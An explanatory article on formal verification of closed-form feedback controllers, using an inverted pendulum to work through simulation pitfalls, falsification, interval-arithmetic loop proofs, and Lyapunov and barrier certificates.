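# Formal verification of closed-form feedback controllers by reachability and Lyapunov methods

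## What it means to verify a closed-form controller

A feedback controller is a rule that uses measurements of a physical system to set an input to it, such as the torque of a motor or the opening of a valve. A closed-form controller is a feedback controller whose rule is one finite formula in the measured quantities, and sometimes in time. Engineers write many such formulas by hand. Others come from a computer search that proposes the shape of the formula, usually together with a numerical optimiser that sets its constants.

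Verifying a controller means proving, from the system's equations and the controller's formula, that the system behaves as required from every starting state in a stated region. The proof applies only to the equations, so measurements are needed to determine how well they describe the actual machine.

### The closed loop

The state of a system is the list of numbers that fixes its future once the inputs are known. For a pendulum on a motorised pivot two numbers are enough: the angle θ, in radians from upright, and the angular velocity ω. The input is the motor's torque u. A differential equation gives the rate at which each state variable changes, as a function of the current state and input. In units that make gravity, mass and length drop out, a frictionless inverted pendulum obeys

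θ' = ω,  ω' = sin θ + u,  with |u| ≤ 2.

The prime marks a rate of change in time, so the left-hand equation defines ω. In the right-hand equation, sin θ is the torque from gravity, which is positive when the pendulum leans to the positive side and so pushes it further from upright. Gravity's torque never exceeds 1, so a motor with a limit of 2 can hold the pendulum at any angle. With the motor off, the pendulum has two equilibria (states where every rate of change is zero), upright and hanging straight down. Only the hanging one is stable, because the slightest lean from upright grows.

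Now take the controller u = −2θ − ω. The term −2θ pushes back in proportion to the lean, and −ω acts as friction. Putting this formula in place of u gives the closed loop:

θ' = ω,  ω' = sin θ − 2θ − ω.

These equations have no input left, so the starting state alone determines the trajectory, the path of the state through time. The upright position at rest is still an equilibrium. From rest at θ = 0.5, the motor applies a torque of −1 against gravity's 0.48, so the pendulum accelerates back towards upright.

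Because of the torque limit, the equations above hold only where |2θ + ω| ≤ 2. Outside that strip the motor saturates, u stays at −2 or +2, and the pendulum follows different equations, so a proof must either keep to the strip or cover the saturated case too. The formula also treats θ as an ordinary number, so after a full turn, at θ = 2π, the controller drives the pendulum all the way back even though it is already upright.

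### Claims about every starting state

The properties that people want to prove about a closed loop all have the same logical shape. Each begins with "for every starting state in this set". The usual ones are these:

- Stability: every trajectory that starts close enough to the equilibrium stays close to it. Asymptotic stability adds that the trajectory converges to the equilibrium, and exponential stability adds a bound on how fast.
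- Convergence from a named set: every trajectory that starts in the set S converges to the equilibrium. In other words, S lies inside the region of attraction.
- Safety: for every start in S and every later time, the state is outside a stated unsafe set.
- Reaching a goal while staying safe: for every start in S there is a finite time at which the state is in a goal set, and until then it is outside the unsafe set.

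Asymptotic stability guarantees convergence only from some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which may be very small. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) therefore treats convergence from a given set S as a separate property. The user chooses S, and the proof must cover all of it.

Stability and safety are also different properties. Suppose the pendulum starts at θ = 0.5, falling outward at ω = 0.6. Under u = −2θ − ω, it swings out to about θ = 0.68 before it turns back and settles upright. If there is an obstacle at θ = 0.6, this trajectory is unsafe even though it converges.

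Simulation cannot establish any of these claims, because each run follows one starting state for a finite time, using a numerical approximation of the equations, while S contains infinitely many states. A run can refute a claim, however; for example, one trajectory that enters the unsafe set disproves safety. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) distinguishes falsification, the search for a violating input, from verification, and classes falsification among the methods with weaker guarantees.

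How much a good average can hide is clear from a study of pendulum controllers by Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*. They used a common benchmark with the same torque limit of ±2 but different physical constants, and a formula from *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021):

u = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12 ω)/cos θ + 0.27.

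Over 100 runs in the benchmark's own simulator, the 2021 formula scored −150 on average and a deep neural network scored −149, where 0 is the best possible score. Cyranka and colleagues then replaced the simulator's rule for stepping the equations forward with another textbook rule, at the same time step. The network scored −138 and the formula −703. From some starting states, the pendulum had settled into a loop that never comes upright. They used interval arithmetic, which carries guaranteed error bounds through every calculation, to prove that such loops exist. They also proved that another formula, which they had tuned themselves, has a loop in the same simulator they tuned it in. These are loops of the stepped equations and not of the continuous pendulum, though for the 2021 formula they persist down to a time step of 0.001. Average scores over sampled runs had not revealed the loops.

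### Two routes to a proof

One way to verify a controller is to find a certificate, a function of the state whose inequalities, if they hold everywhere in a region, prove a property of every trajectory there. The idea comes from energy. If some quantity is lowest at the upright position and falls along every trajectory, the pendulum must end up upright. The quantity's rate of change at a given state follows from its formula and the closed-loop equations at that state, which is why, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes, Lyapunov's direct method establishes stability without solving the differential equation. A certificate for stability is a Lyapunov function, and one for safety is a barrier function. Both give guarantees for all time. The hard part is finding the function and then showing that its inequalities, called proof obligations, hold at every state in the region, not just at the states someone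 tried.

Reachability analysis instead follows all the trajectories together. The reachable set at time t contains every state the closed loop can be in at t, over all allowed starting states and disturbances. A reachability tool begins with the whole starting set and moves it forward in small steps up to a chosen horizon T. If no set along the way touches the unsafe set, the controller is safe until T. If one of them lies entirely inside the goal set, every trajectory has reached the goal by then. The method does not require finding a Lyapunov function, but its guarantees normally end at T, and the computed sets tend to grow as the steps accumulate.

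### Soundness, and what a failed proof means

The exact reachable set of a nonlinear system generally cannot be computed, so tools compute an over-approximation, a larger set guaranteed to contain it. *Power System CBFs* (2026) calls the resulting safety certificate "sound and one-sided". If the over-approximation avoids the unsafe set, the true reachable set does too, but an overlap may come only from the added states and so does not prove the controller unsafe. For example, the earlier pendulum swings out to 0.68, so its controller is safe from that start if the unsafe region begins at 0.7. A tool whose enclosure reaches 0.72 will fail to prove this, though a tighter enclosure, for instance from smaller steps, may succeed.

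A method is sound if it never yields a proof of a false property. A sound method can still end without an answer, and practical tools often do. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies the verifier α,β-CROWN to control problems. The verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or, if its time budget runs out before it has proved the inequality or found a violation, "unknown". When it checks a candidate Lyapunov function, "falsified" means that some state violates the inequality. This rules out the candidate, but the controller may still be stable, with a different Lyapunov function to prove it. Only a trajectory that violates the required property counts against the controller.

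Reachability tools use floating-point numbers and intricate optimisations, so an implementation can be unsound even when its method is sound on paper. In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, Qian and Platzer (2026) extracted 17 certificates from three well-known tools and checked them with a program written in the proof assistant Lean. Each certificate records, step by step, why an enclosure should contain all trajectories. All eight certificates from Ariadne passed, while all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach failed, eight of them at the first step. An enclosure can still contain all trajectories when its certificate is rejected, but Qian and Platzer traced the failures to faults in the implementations and used those faults to produce incorrect enclosures on other problems.

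### How a search finds a formula

Genetic programming works on expression trees, which have operators such as + and × at the branching points and variables and constants at the tips. The tree for −2θ − ω has a subtraction at the root, with the product of −2 and θ on one side and ω on the other. The program keeps a population of trees, simulates the controller each one encodes and scores the runs. It then builds new trees from the better ones, by swapping branches between two of them or replacing a branch at random, and repeats. De Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024) evolve controllers this way in *Discovering Dynamic Symbolic Policies with Genetic Programming* to get control laws that a person can read.

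Symbolic regression fits a formula to data, which may be recordings of a good controller, often a neural network. Cyranka and colleagues trained a network on the pendulum, sampled states from its training, and ran an evolutionary search for short formulas that reproduce the network's outputs at those states. The fitted formulas performed poorly, with an average score of −1061. Optimising only the constants, directly for the score, raised it to between −165 and −207, depending on the optimiser. Much of such a formula's performance therefore comes from tuning the constants after the fit has set its structure.

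A language model can write the controller as code. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025), the prompt contains a task description and two earlier programs that scored well, and the model writes a new program meant to improve on them. A script then replaces every number in it with an adjustable parameter, in most cases fewer than 20 in total, and an optimiser tunes these in simulation. Programs that score well go into a database used for later prompts. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the total score and a breakdown by scenario and by score component, so that it can revise the weakest part.

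All of these searches score controllers in simulation, so the winning controller has a good average score but no guarantee. Verification is a separate step, and it covers only the properties someone specified. Siboni and colleagues proved key safety properties for all 174 of their steel-rolling controllers, but the best one still stalled under unfamiliar conditions because none of the properties they checked required it to make progress.

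### Are formulas easier to verify than neural networks?

Many people who search for formulas expect closed-form controllers to be easier to verify than neural ones. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents its method as a step towards "transparent and verifiable" controllers. The expectation is sensible because the pendulum's closed loop contains a single nonlinear term, sin θ, whereas a neural controller may put thousands of nonlinear operations into the same equation. A verifier must bound every one of them. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) explains that the looseness of those bounds accumulates in a feedback loop because the network's output at one step affects its input at the next.

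Earlier work follows this reasoning. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the neural network verifiers of the time were ineffective for controllers that must be safe over an infinite horizon. It instead derives a simple program from the network, verifies that program, and runs it alongside the network as a safeguard. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) restricts its backup controllers to a compact symbolic form because automatic verification works better on them.

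The gap between verifying formulas and verifying neural networks looks smaller today. α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds on an expression over a box of states, splits the box where the bounds are too loose, and processes tens of thousands of pieces at once on a GPU. Li and colleagues use it on closed loops that contain neural networks, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives verification results for neural controllers on benchmarks from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. Formulas benefit too, since α,β-CROWN handles sines, products and quotients as readily as network layers. A formula may still take less computation to verify, but measuring the difference requires testing both kinds of controller on the same system and property.

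A short formula can still be hard to verify. The 2021 pendulum formula, for example, divides by cos θ, which is zero when the pendulum is horizontal, so any proof that covers a full swing has to deal with a torque that jumps between its two limits there. A formula can also be easy to analyse and still be a bad controller. Cyranka and colleagues found more persistent bad trajectories in their formulas than in the deep network, with a ten-neuron network in between. On their evidence, a search that favours short formulas may well produce controllers that lack the desired property, and a sound verifier will never find a proof for them.

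## Preparing a searched formula and trying to refute it

The output of a search is a formula with an average score. The formula may still divide by zero, depend on limits that exist only in the simulator, or hold the system at the wrong point, and a solver can run for hours on a proof that one of these faults makes impossible. A few checks, most of them pencil-and-paper work, find the faults beforehand. The pendulum formula from *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* is a good test case, because it scored well and has all of them:

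u = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12 ω)/cos θ + 0.27

The method behind it also had a better average rank across eight benchmark tasks than seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

### The simulator's own equations

The benchmark's pendulum is harder to control than the one in the previous section. Cyranka and colleagues print its equations in their appendix. With length and mass 1 and gravity 10, they are

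θ' = ω,  ω' = 15 sin θ + 3u.

The simulator clips u to ±2 and ω to ±8, and advances in steps of h = 0.05 seconds. Gravity contributes up to 15 to the acceleration and the motor at most 6, so the motor can hold the pendulum still only where |sin θ| ≤ 0.4, which near the top means within 23.6° of upright. From further out, a controller has to swing the pendulum to build up speed. The previous section's constants make the motor twice as strong as gravity, so a proof that uses them would not apply to this simulator.

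### Divisions

Each division in the formula requires checking whether its denominator can reach zero inside the region of the proof. Here the denominator is cos θ, which is zero at ±90°, where the torque jumps between its limits. At 90° with ω = −4.29, the numerator is also zero, so the formula has no value.

Simulation does not reveal this, because a floating-point angle almost never gives a cosine of exactly zero, and clipping reduces an enormous output to 2. A verifier that evaluates the formula over a box of states containing 90° gets an unbounded range. Cyranka and colleagues wrote their proof code to stop with an error whenever a box contains a point where the equations are undefined or not smooth, so an evaluation that finishes proves that the box contains no such point.

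If the proof needs only a region near upright, the pole lies outside it and does no harm. Otherwise one can split the region at ±90° and use the clipping to get rid of the division. Where cos θ > 0, the clipped torque equals −2 exactly when

13.39 sin θ + 3.12 ω ≥ (2.27 − 7.08 sin θ) cos θ,

and a solver can handle that condition without dividing by anything.

Other poles are harder to spot. Cyranka and colleagues also searched for formulas for the cart-pole, a pole hinged to a cart that a motor pushes along a track. The denominator of one of them, with constants as printed, is

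−0.75 (3.25 sin θ + 0.66 ω)(9.13 sin θ + 1.20 ω) − 0.14.

The two brackets can have opposite signs, so the expression can reach zero even though it looks as if it is always negative. With the pole at 30°, it is zero at ω ≈ −2.7 and ω ≈ −3.6, speeds the pole might well have on its way up. The other two cart-pole formulas in the paper's appendix have zeros of the same kind.

### Clipping

The 2021 pendulum formula reaches the motor's torque limit at small lean angles. With the pendulum at rest, its raw output passes −2 at a lean of 6.3° in the positive direction and +2 at 4.8° in the negative direction. Over most of the state space, the controller therefore applies full torque in one direction or the other, and a proof limited to the unsaturated strip covers very little.

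A real pendulum has no clip on its speed, and without that clip a short calculation refutes the formula. Suppose the pendulum spins forward and its speed never drops below 5.1. The term in ω then dominates, and the clipped torque is −2 above the horizontal and +2 below it. The motor adds as much energy over the lower half-turn as it removes over the upper one, so the pendulum returns to the same speed after each full turn and spins forever. Starting upright at ω = 6 produces this motion.

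The simulator never shows this motion because it clips the speed at 8, which the pendulum would exceed near the bottom. The clip acts as a brake that the physical pendulum doesn't have. Friction would slow a real pendulum, but the equations leave it out, and an argument that relies on friction should include it in the model.

### Whether the target is an equilibrium

At θ = 0 and ω = 0 the formula's output is 0.27, so the pendulum accelerates away from upright at 0.81. It can rest only where the motor cancels gravity, at u = −5 sin θ. Putting the formula in for u gives

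2.08 sin θ + 13.39 tan θ = 0.27,

with the solution θ = 0.01745, or 1.0°. This shifted equilibrium is stable: the linearised closed loop has eigenvalues −4.68 ± 4.95i, and negative real parts mean that small disturbances die out.

The error barely affects the score. Each step subtracts θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u² from the score, which is about 0.0003 at the shifted equilibrium, or 0.06 over a 200-step episode. The formula's average score is −150, so an optimiser gains almost nothing by removing the offset.

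The offset rules out a proof of convergence to upright, because no Lyapunov function can have its minimum at a state that trajectories leave. One remedy is to delete the 0.27 and score the formula again. Another is to change the claim to convergence to the 1.0° point, whose position is then given as an interval, or to convergence into a small neighbourhood of upright.

The same equation gives the other resting points. One lies 1.4° from hanging straight down and is unstable. Two more, at ±23.6°, are also unstable, and there the motor at its limit exactly balances gravity. A starting set that contains any of these states cannot be a region of attraction. No search over continuous controllers could remove them all, because the acceleration at rest, 15 sin θ + 3u, must fall through zero at a stable upright position and therefore rise through zero somewhere else in the turn. Convergence from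 every state can therefore never be proved for a continuous pendulum controller, and any convergence claim must be limited to a region.

### Changing the integrator and the time step

A simulator replaces the differential equation with a stepping rule. Explicit Euler computes the new angle and speed from the old state. Semi-implicit Euler, the benchmark's rule, updates the speed first, then uses the new speed to update the angle. Both approach the true motion as the step size h shrinks, so behaviour that appears under only one rule comes from the stepping, not the pendulum.

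Cyranka and colleagues ran this check on the 2021 formula and on controllers of their own, to see whether the fault lay in that formula's division. Their own formulas are the ones described earlier, fitted to a deep network's outputs at sampled states and then tuned. The regression program, PySR, could use only addition, multiplication, division and scaling, with a cap on the number of operators. For the tuning they used either gradient descent through a differentiable copy of the simulator or CMA-ES, which samples sets of constants and moves towards those that score well. The nine-operator formula tuned by gradients is

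u = −((1.30 ω + 4.18 sin θ) cos θ + 0.36 sin θ)/0.52,

with no division by anything that varies. They also fitted a network with ten neurons to the same states. The table gives mean scores over 100 episodes; all the tuning took place under the conditions of the first column.

| Controller | Semi-implicit, h = 0.05 | Explicit, h = 0.05 | Semi-implicit, h = 0.025 | Explicit, h = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
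| 2021 formula | −150 | −703 | −318 | −994 |
| Nine operators, tuned by gradients | −207 | −604 | −431 | −910 |
| Nine operators, tuned by CMA-ES | −165 | −659 | −331 | −1020 |
| Ten-neuron network | −157 | −304 | −311 | −290 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −298 | −278 |

Scores are comparable only between columns with the same step size. Halving the step doubles the number of steps over which the score accumulates, so the deep network's change from −149 to −298 does not mean it performs worse. The same doubling explains nearly all of the 2021 formula's drop from −150 to −318, although Cyranka and colleagues count the halved step as a second failure of that formula. The formula does fail when the integrator changes, and a finer step does not fix this, since at h = 0.025 all three formulas still score far worse under explicit Euler. The ten-neuron network also scored worse under explicit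 Euler at the coarse step, but at h = 0.025 its scores under the two integrators agree, so its lower score came from the time discretization.

Linearising around the equilibrium would have missed this, because the 1.0° point is stable under both rules. The bad runs end up in a loop in which the pendulum repeatedly goes over the top. At the finest step tested, h = 0.001, it crosses upright at about 1.8 rad/s. The motor brakes at full torque, but the pendulum is still moving when it reaches 23.6°, where gravity overpowers the motor. Below the horizontal, cos θ changes sign, so the torque acts in the direction of motion and the speed rises until it reaches the clip at 8.

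The proven loops also suggest that the continuous equation with the speed clip has such a loop, though the theorems cover only the stepped versions. As h falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the lap time rises from 1.66 to 1.84 seconds under explicit Euler and falls from 2.02 to 1.87 seconds under the semi-implicit rule, so both approach about 1.85 seconds. All the proven loops of the 2021 formula run counter-clockwise. Those of the formulas without an offset run in both directions, often in mirror-image pairs, so the 0.27 offset probably causes the asymmetry as well.

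### Searching for bad trajectories

Random test runs are a weak way to find rare failures. Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a controller passes on all of 40 random seeds, its failure rate is at most 7.2%, with 95% confidence. Five passes in five runs give an upper bound of 45%. In their benchmark, *ControlHarbor*, language-model agents write controllers as short programs without neural networks. In 42 of the 115 sessions that failed, the agent's last run on its five visible seeds had met the 90% pass mark.

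Cyranka and colleagues tried to falsify the finished controllers by using CMA-ES to search for starting states whose trajectories accumulate the largest penalty over a fixed number of steps. Their program ranks these candidates, looks for a periodic orbit near part of each trajectory, and tries to prove that the orbit exists. It also tries to prove that the trajectory stays at least a stated distance from the target for its whole length. They call a trajectory persistent if this second proof succeeds.

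For the pendulum, the penalty is the negative of the score. Over 1,000 steps in the benchmark's own simulator, the worst trajectory found scored −426 for the deep network and −9869.6 for a nine-operator formula. The second score is 1,000 times −π², the per-step score for hanging straight down without moving, so this trajectory was just the bottom equilibrium, which could have been found without a search by listing the resting points by hand. The loops are a more serious finding. For the gradient-tuned formula in the benchmark's own simulator, each loop lasts 35 to 38 steps.

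The cart-pole needed a better penalty. The benchmark's score is the sum of cos θ over 500 steps, and an episode ends if the cart leaves its track. If the track had no end, a controller that balances the pole while the cart speeds away would score well. Cyranka and colleagues therefore removed the early ending and added half the squared speeds of the cart and pole to the penalty. The search then found this behaviour in a formula with 21 operators. The pole settled about 0.01 radians from upright while the cart kept accelerating.

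The cart-pole's average scores follow the same pattern as the pendulum's. In the simulator used for tuning, which for the cart-pole was explicit Euler at h = 0.01, the formula scored 334, a 25-neuron network 333 and the deep network 383. Under the semi-implicit rule, they scored 220, 273 and 381, respectively.

The worst cases follow a less clear pattern. Over 2,000 steps of the semi-implicit rule, the largest penalty found was about 41,000 for the formula and 2.7 million for the small network. The search found no comparable penalty for the deep network at that step size, but at h = 0.005 it found a trajectory with a penalty of 396,000.

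### Proving that a loop exists

A simulated pendulum might circle for a minute only because of rounding errors. Cyranka and colleagues rule this out with a Newton-type theorem. Let g be one step of the simulator, including the controller and clips. A list X of m states is a loop if g takes each state to the next and the last back to the first, up to whole turns of the angle. Let G(X) be the vector of all the mismatches, so that X is a loop when G(X) = 0. For the 2021 formula's 28-step loop at h = 0.05, this gives 56 equations in 56 unknowns.

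Ordinary numerical work supplies an approximate solution X̄ and a matrix A close to the inverse of the Jacobian DG(X̄), the matrix of partial derivatives. Interval arithmetic then gives guaranteed upper bounds on three quantities:

- Y bounds ‖A G(X̄)‖, the length of the next Newton step.
- Z₀ bounds ‖I − A DG(X̄)‖, the error in A as an inverse.
- Z₂ bounds ‖A (DG(X̄ + δ) − DG(X̄))‖ for every ‖δ‖ ≤ r, the most the Jacobian varies within distance r of X̄.

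If Z₀ + Z₂ < 1 and Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) ≤ r, then exactly one true solution lies within r of X̄. This holds because the map T(X) = X − A G(X) multiplies distances inside this ball by at most Z₀ + Z₂ and moves the centre by at most Y. T therefore sends the ball into itself, and its iterates converge to a single fixed point, where G is zero.

For example, the theorem can locate the square root of 2. Let G(x) = x² − 2, x̄ = 1.414, A = 0.3536 and r = 0.01. Then Y is about 0.000214, Z₀ is 0.00002 and Z₂ is 0.0071. The quotient is 0.000216, well below r, so an exact root lies within 0.000216 of 1.414.

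A loop that takes 1.85 seconds may not fit a whole number of steps, and then the stepped system may drift around it without ever repeating exactly. When this happens, Cyranka and colleagues treat the step size h as an unknown too, add one equation, and obtain a loop at a step size very close to the one they wanted.

The theorem proves that a loop exists, but not that nearby trajectories converge to it. Cyranka and colleagues infer convergence from how the search works, since a simulated run does not stay long near a loop that repels it. Interval methods can also prove convergence. *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis* (2026) uses them to show that one starting point of a small map converges to a cycle of period four.

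Proving that a finite trajectory is bad requires another method, which runs the simulator in interval arithmetic from a tiny box around the starting state. The box widens at every step, and one 1,000-step pendulum proof needed 163-bit numbers. With the deep cart-pole network, whose two layers have 400 and 300 neurons, the intervals grew too wide to bound the penalties. The loop theorem still worked for that network because it checks all the steps together, without carrying error from one step to the next.

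Size has since become less of an obstacle to this kind of proof. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) gives an interval proof of an eight-step loop in an 896-dimensional map built from a complete transformer, the type of network behind language models. It also proves that the loop attracts nearby states. A separate program rechecked the final inequalities in exact arithmetic, but not the large matrix computations they depend on.

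### Formulas against networks

Cyranka and colleagues conclude that robustness grows with the number of parameters. Their average scores fit that conclusion, but the evidence is narrow because they tested only two small systems, built their own formulas by imitating a network, and tuned the constants with only one stepping rule. The worst cases fit less well, since the small cart-pole network's worst trajectory was far worse than the formula's. The loops they proved to exist for the deep cart-pole network are harmless because the pole stays within about 3.5° of upright, but the 396,000 penalty at the halved step is not harmless.

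Networks can be fragile by other measures too. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimated Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which neighbouring trajectories separate, for networks trained with three leading algorithms. On the harder simulated walking and running tasks, the largest exponent was positive, which indicates chaos. Runs that began 0.0001 apart drifted far from each other.

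In the most direct later comparison, Wei and colleagues scored designed controllers and trained networks on the same simulated robots. Some designed controllers matched a network's score on a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Most of these were linear formulas with gains set by an automatic search, and they were brittle. The best hopper formula reached 98% of the network's score but fell on every run with a 20% heavier torso, 30% less friction, 20% weaker motors or 10% stronger gravity. The network fell on every run under two of these changes.

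Results changed when the task itself required robustness. On a simulated humanoid, two of nine sessions produced a walker based on SIMBICON, a textbook balance method from 2007. It matched the network's score and stayed up in at least 94% of runs under every change, including a 75-newton push. A network trained with randomised physics and pushes did not meet that target. Under 100-newton pushes, however, a network also trained on noise and delay did better, passing 95% of runs compared with 67.5% for the best designed controller.

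These simulated tests prove nothing about other starting states. They suggest that the conditions used in designing a controller matter more than whether it is a formula or a network. A formula search can vary these conditions with little extra computation by scoring every candidate under a second integrator and a few altered constants.

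## Proving stability and safety with a Lyapunov function

Once hand checks and a search for bad trajectories have turned up nothing against a controller, the next step is to look for a proof. The pendulum from the first section is small enough to work through on paper. With the controller u = −2θ − ω, and the motor below its torque limit of 2, the closed loop is

θ' = ω,  ω' = sin θ − 2θ − ω.

### Lyapunov's conditions

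Let x be the state, x* the target and V a smooth function of the state. V' is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory through x. By the chain rule, V' adds up, over the state variables, V's slope in each variable times that variable's rate of change. V is a Lyapunov function on a region around x* if three conditions hold there:

- V(x*) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 at every other state.
- V'(x) < 0 at every other state.

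These conditions imply stability. On the surface of any small ball around the target, V has a smallest value m above zero. Because V is continuous and equals zero at the target, it is below m at every point close enough to the target. A trajectory that starts at such a point cannot leave the ball, because V would have to rise to at least m and it only decreases along trajectories.

The Lyapunov conditions also imply convergence. Along a trajectory, V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit L. Suppose L were positive. The trajectory would then stay forever in a closed, bounded set that excludes the target. On that set V' has a negative maximum −k, so V would reach zero by time V(start)/k, which contradicts L being positive. So L is zero, and because V is zero only at the target, the trajectory converges to the target.

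Both arguments require the trajectory to stay where the conditions hold, and sublevel sets guarantee this. If the set V ≤ c is bounded and lies inside that region, no trajectory starting in it can leave, because V would have to rise above c. The whole set is then a region of attraction. To prove convergence from a given starting set, Edwards and colleagues require a c for which V ≤ c contains that set and the three conditions hold throughout V ≤ c.

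To prove global stability, the conditions must hold at every state, and V must also grow without bound in every direction. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025), in *Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions*, call this property radial unboundedness. Without it, some sublevel sets are unbounded, and a trajectory could diverge even as V decreases.

### A certificate for the pendulum

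Near upright, sin θ is almost θ, and the closed loop becomes the linear system θ' = ω, ω' = −θ − ω. In matrix form this is x' = Ax, where A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, −1). For a linear system a quadratic function V = xᵀPx is enough. Its derivative is xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x, so one can choose the derivative first and solve for P. The usual choice is −(θ² + ω²), which gives the Lyapunov equation

AᵀP + PA = −I.

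Writing V = pθ² + 2qθω + rω², the equation reduces to −2q = −1, p − q − r = 0 and 2q − 2r = −1. The solution is q = 1/2, r = 1, p = 3/2, so

V = 1.5θ² + θω + ω².

This function is positive everywhere except upright at rest. The method works for any stable linearisation and takes little computation. According to *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013), a linear system is asymptotically stable exactly when the Lyapunov equation has a positive definite solution P, and the number of arithmetic steps needed to solve it grows as the cube of the number of states.

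So far V is a certificate for the linear system only. For the real pendulum, let ρ = 1 − (sin θ)/θ, the fraction by which the sine falls short of the angle. Then sin θ = (1 − ρ)θ, the second equation becomes ω' = −(1 + ρ)θ − ω, and

V' = (3θ + ω)ω + (θ + 2ω)(−(1 + ρ)θ − ω) = −[(1 + ρ)θ² + 2ρθω + ω²].

For a fixed ρ, the bracket is a quadratic in θ and ω that is positive away from zero exactly when ρ² < 1 + ρ, which holds for ρ between −0.618 and 1.618. The actual ρ ranges from zero at upright to about 1.217 near θ = ±4.49, so V' is negative at every state except the target. V also grows in every direction, so with an unlimited motor the pendulum converges to θ = 0 from every angle and speed.

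### What the torque limit does to the proof

At θ = 2, ω = 1, the formula gives a torque of −5, but the motor can supply only −2. With the actual torque, V' is 7 − 4.36 = 2.64, so V rises there. The certificate no longer covers every state once the equations include the torque limit.

The repair is to find a sublevel set on which the motor never reaches its limit. For a linear expression kᵀx, the largest absolute value on V ≤ c is √(c kᵀP⁻¹k). With k = (2, 1) this gives

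largest |u| on V ≤ c = √(2.8c).

Setting it equal to 2 gives c = 10/7, about 1.43. On the resulting ellipse, the same formula with k = (1, 0) and k = (0, 1) bounds |θ| by about 1.07 rad (61°) and |ω| by 1.31. The unsaturated equations are correct there and V' is negative, so every trajectory that starts inside the ellipse converges. This includes the earlier example, which started at θ = 0.5, falling outward at 0.6, where V = 1.035.

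The certificate also bounds the speed of convergence. On the ellipse, ρ is at most 0.18, so V' ≤ −0.49V and the distance from the target is at most 1.62 e^(−0.245t) times its starting value. This bound is conservative, since the linearised system decays about twice as fast, as e^(−0.5t).

The whole strip |2θ + ω| ≤ 2 cannot be claimed, even though the unsaturated equations and V' < 0 both hold there, because trajectories can leave it. For example, the trajectory starting at θ = −3, ω = 7 leaves the strip within a tenth of a time unit. Outside the strip, V' < 0 is no longer known to hold, so we cannot conclude where the trajectory ends up.

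Certifying a larger region also requires proving that V' < 0 when the torque is at its limit. Numerically, this condition first fails at V ≈ 2.88, near θ = 0.94, ω = 0.86. The area of V ≤ c is proportional to c, so the same V can certify about twice the area if a solver proves the extra inequality, which contains a sine.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function B proves safety with the following conditions, in the form that Edwards and colleagues use:

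- B ≤ 0 on the starting set.
- B > 0 on the unsafe set.
- B' < 0 wherever B = 0.

A trajectory would have to cross B = 0 from below to become unsafe, and the last condition rules that out. The first two conditions involve only the specification, so the dynamics matter only on the surface B = 0.

Any sublevel set of a Lyapunov function supplies a barrier, B = V − c, though often a crude one. From θ = 0.5, ω = 0.6 the pendulum swings out to 0.68. The set V ≤ 1.035, which has this start on its edge, extends to θ = 0.91, so it cannot prove that the pendulum misses an obstacle at 0.75. Another quadratic can:

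B = 2.2θ² + 0.6θω + ω² − 1.09.

It is zero at the start. The set B ≤ 0 extends only to θ = 0.72, so B is positive at the obstacle and beyond, and the torque on the set never exceeds 1.61. The derivative is

B' = −0.6(1 + ρ)θ² + (1.8 − 2ρ)θω − 1.4ω²,

which is negative away from the origin if 3.36(1 + ρ) > (1.8 − 2ρ)². At ρ = 0 the two sides are 3.36 and 3.24, and as ρ grows towards 0.09, its limit on this set, the left side rises and the right side falls. This B is a worse guide to the region of attraction than V, and it is useless against an obstacle at 0.7. Certificates are specific to the property they prove.

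### When the derivative is only non-positive

Energy-like functions often satisfy only V' ≤ 0, because friction removes energy only while something moves. Trajectories still cannot leave the sublevel sets of such a function, but proving convergence takes an additional argument. By LaSalle's invariance principle, a bounded trajectory approaches the largest invariant set inside the states where V' = 0. A set is invariant if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves. If the largest such set is just the target, and V is positive elsewhere and radially unbounded, convergence is global.

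The torque-limited pendulum shows what this can add. Let s(z) be z clipped to the range from −2 to 2, so that the motor's torque is −s(2θ + ω), and define

E = ω²/2 + ∫₀^θ (s(2z) − sin z) dz.

E is positive away from the target, because s(2z) is larger than sin z for every positive z and smaller for every negative one, and it grows in every direction. The sines cancel in the derivative:

E' = −ω [s(2θ + ω) − s(2θ)].

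Clipping never reverses the order of two numbers, so the bracket is either zero or has the same sign as ω, and E' ≤ 0 everywhere. E' is zero when ω = 0 or when both clipped terms are at the same limit.

No trajectory can remain in those states forever except at the target. If ω = 0 and θ is not 0, the acceleration sin θ − s(2θ) is not zero, so the pendulum starts to move at once. If both terms stay at +2, the acceleration is sin θ − 2, which is at most −1, so the pendulum falls back until θ < 1 and the terms are no longer both at the limit. The same argument with the signs reversed covers −2. The torque-limited pendulum therefore converges to the target from every state.

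With the limit, V no longer proves global stability, but the controller still succeeds from every state. This does not contradict the earlier result that no continuous pendulum controller can do so, because that result assumed the same torque at θ and θ + 2π. This controller counts full turns and unwinds them all. The proof with E relies on LaSalle's principle, which gives no rate of convergence.

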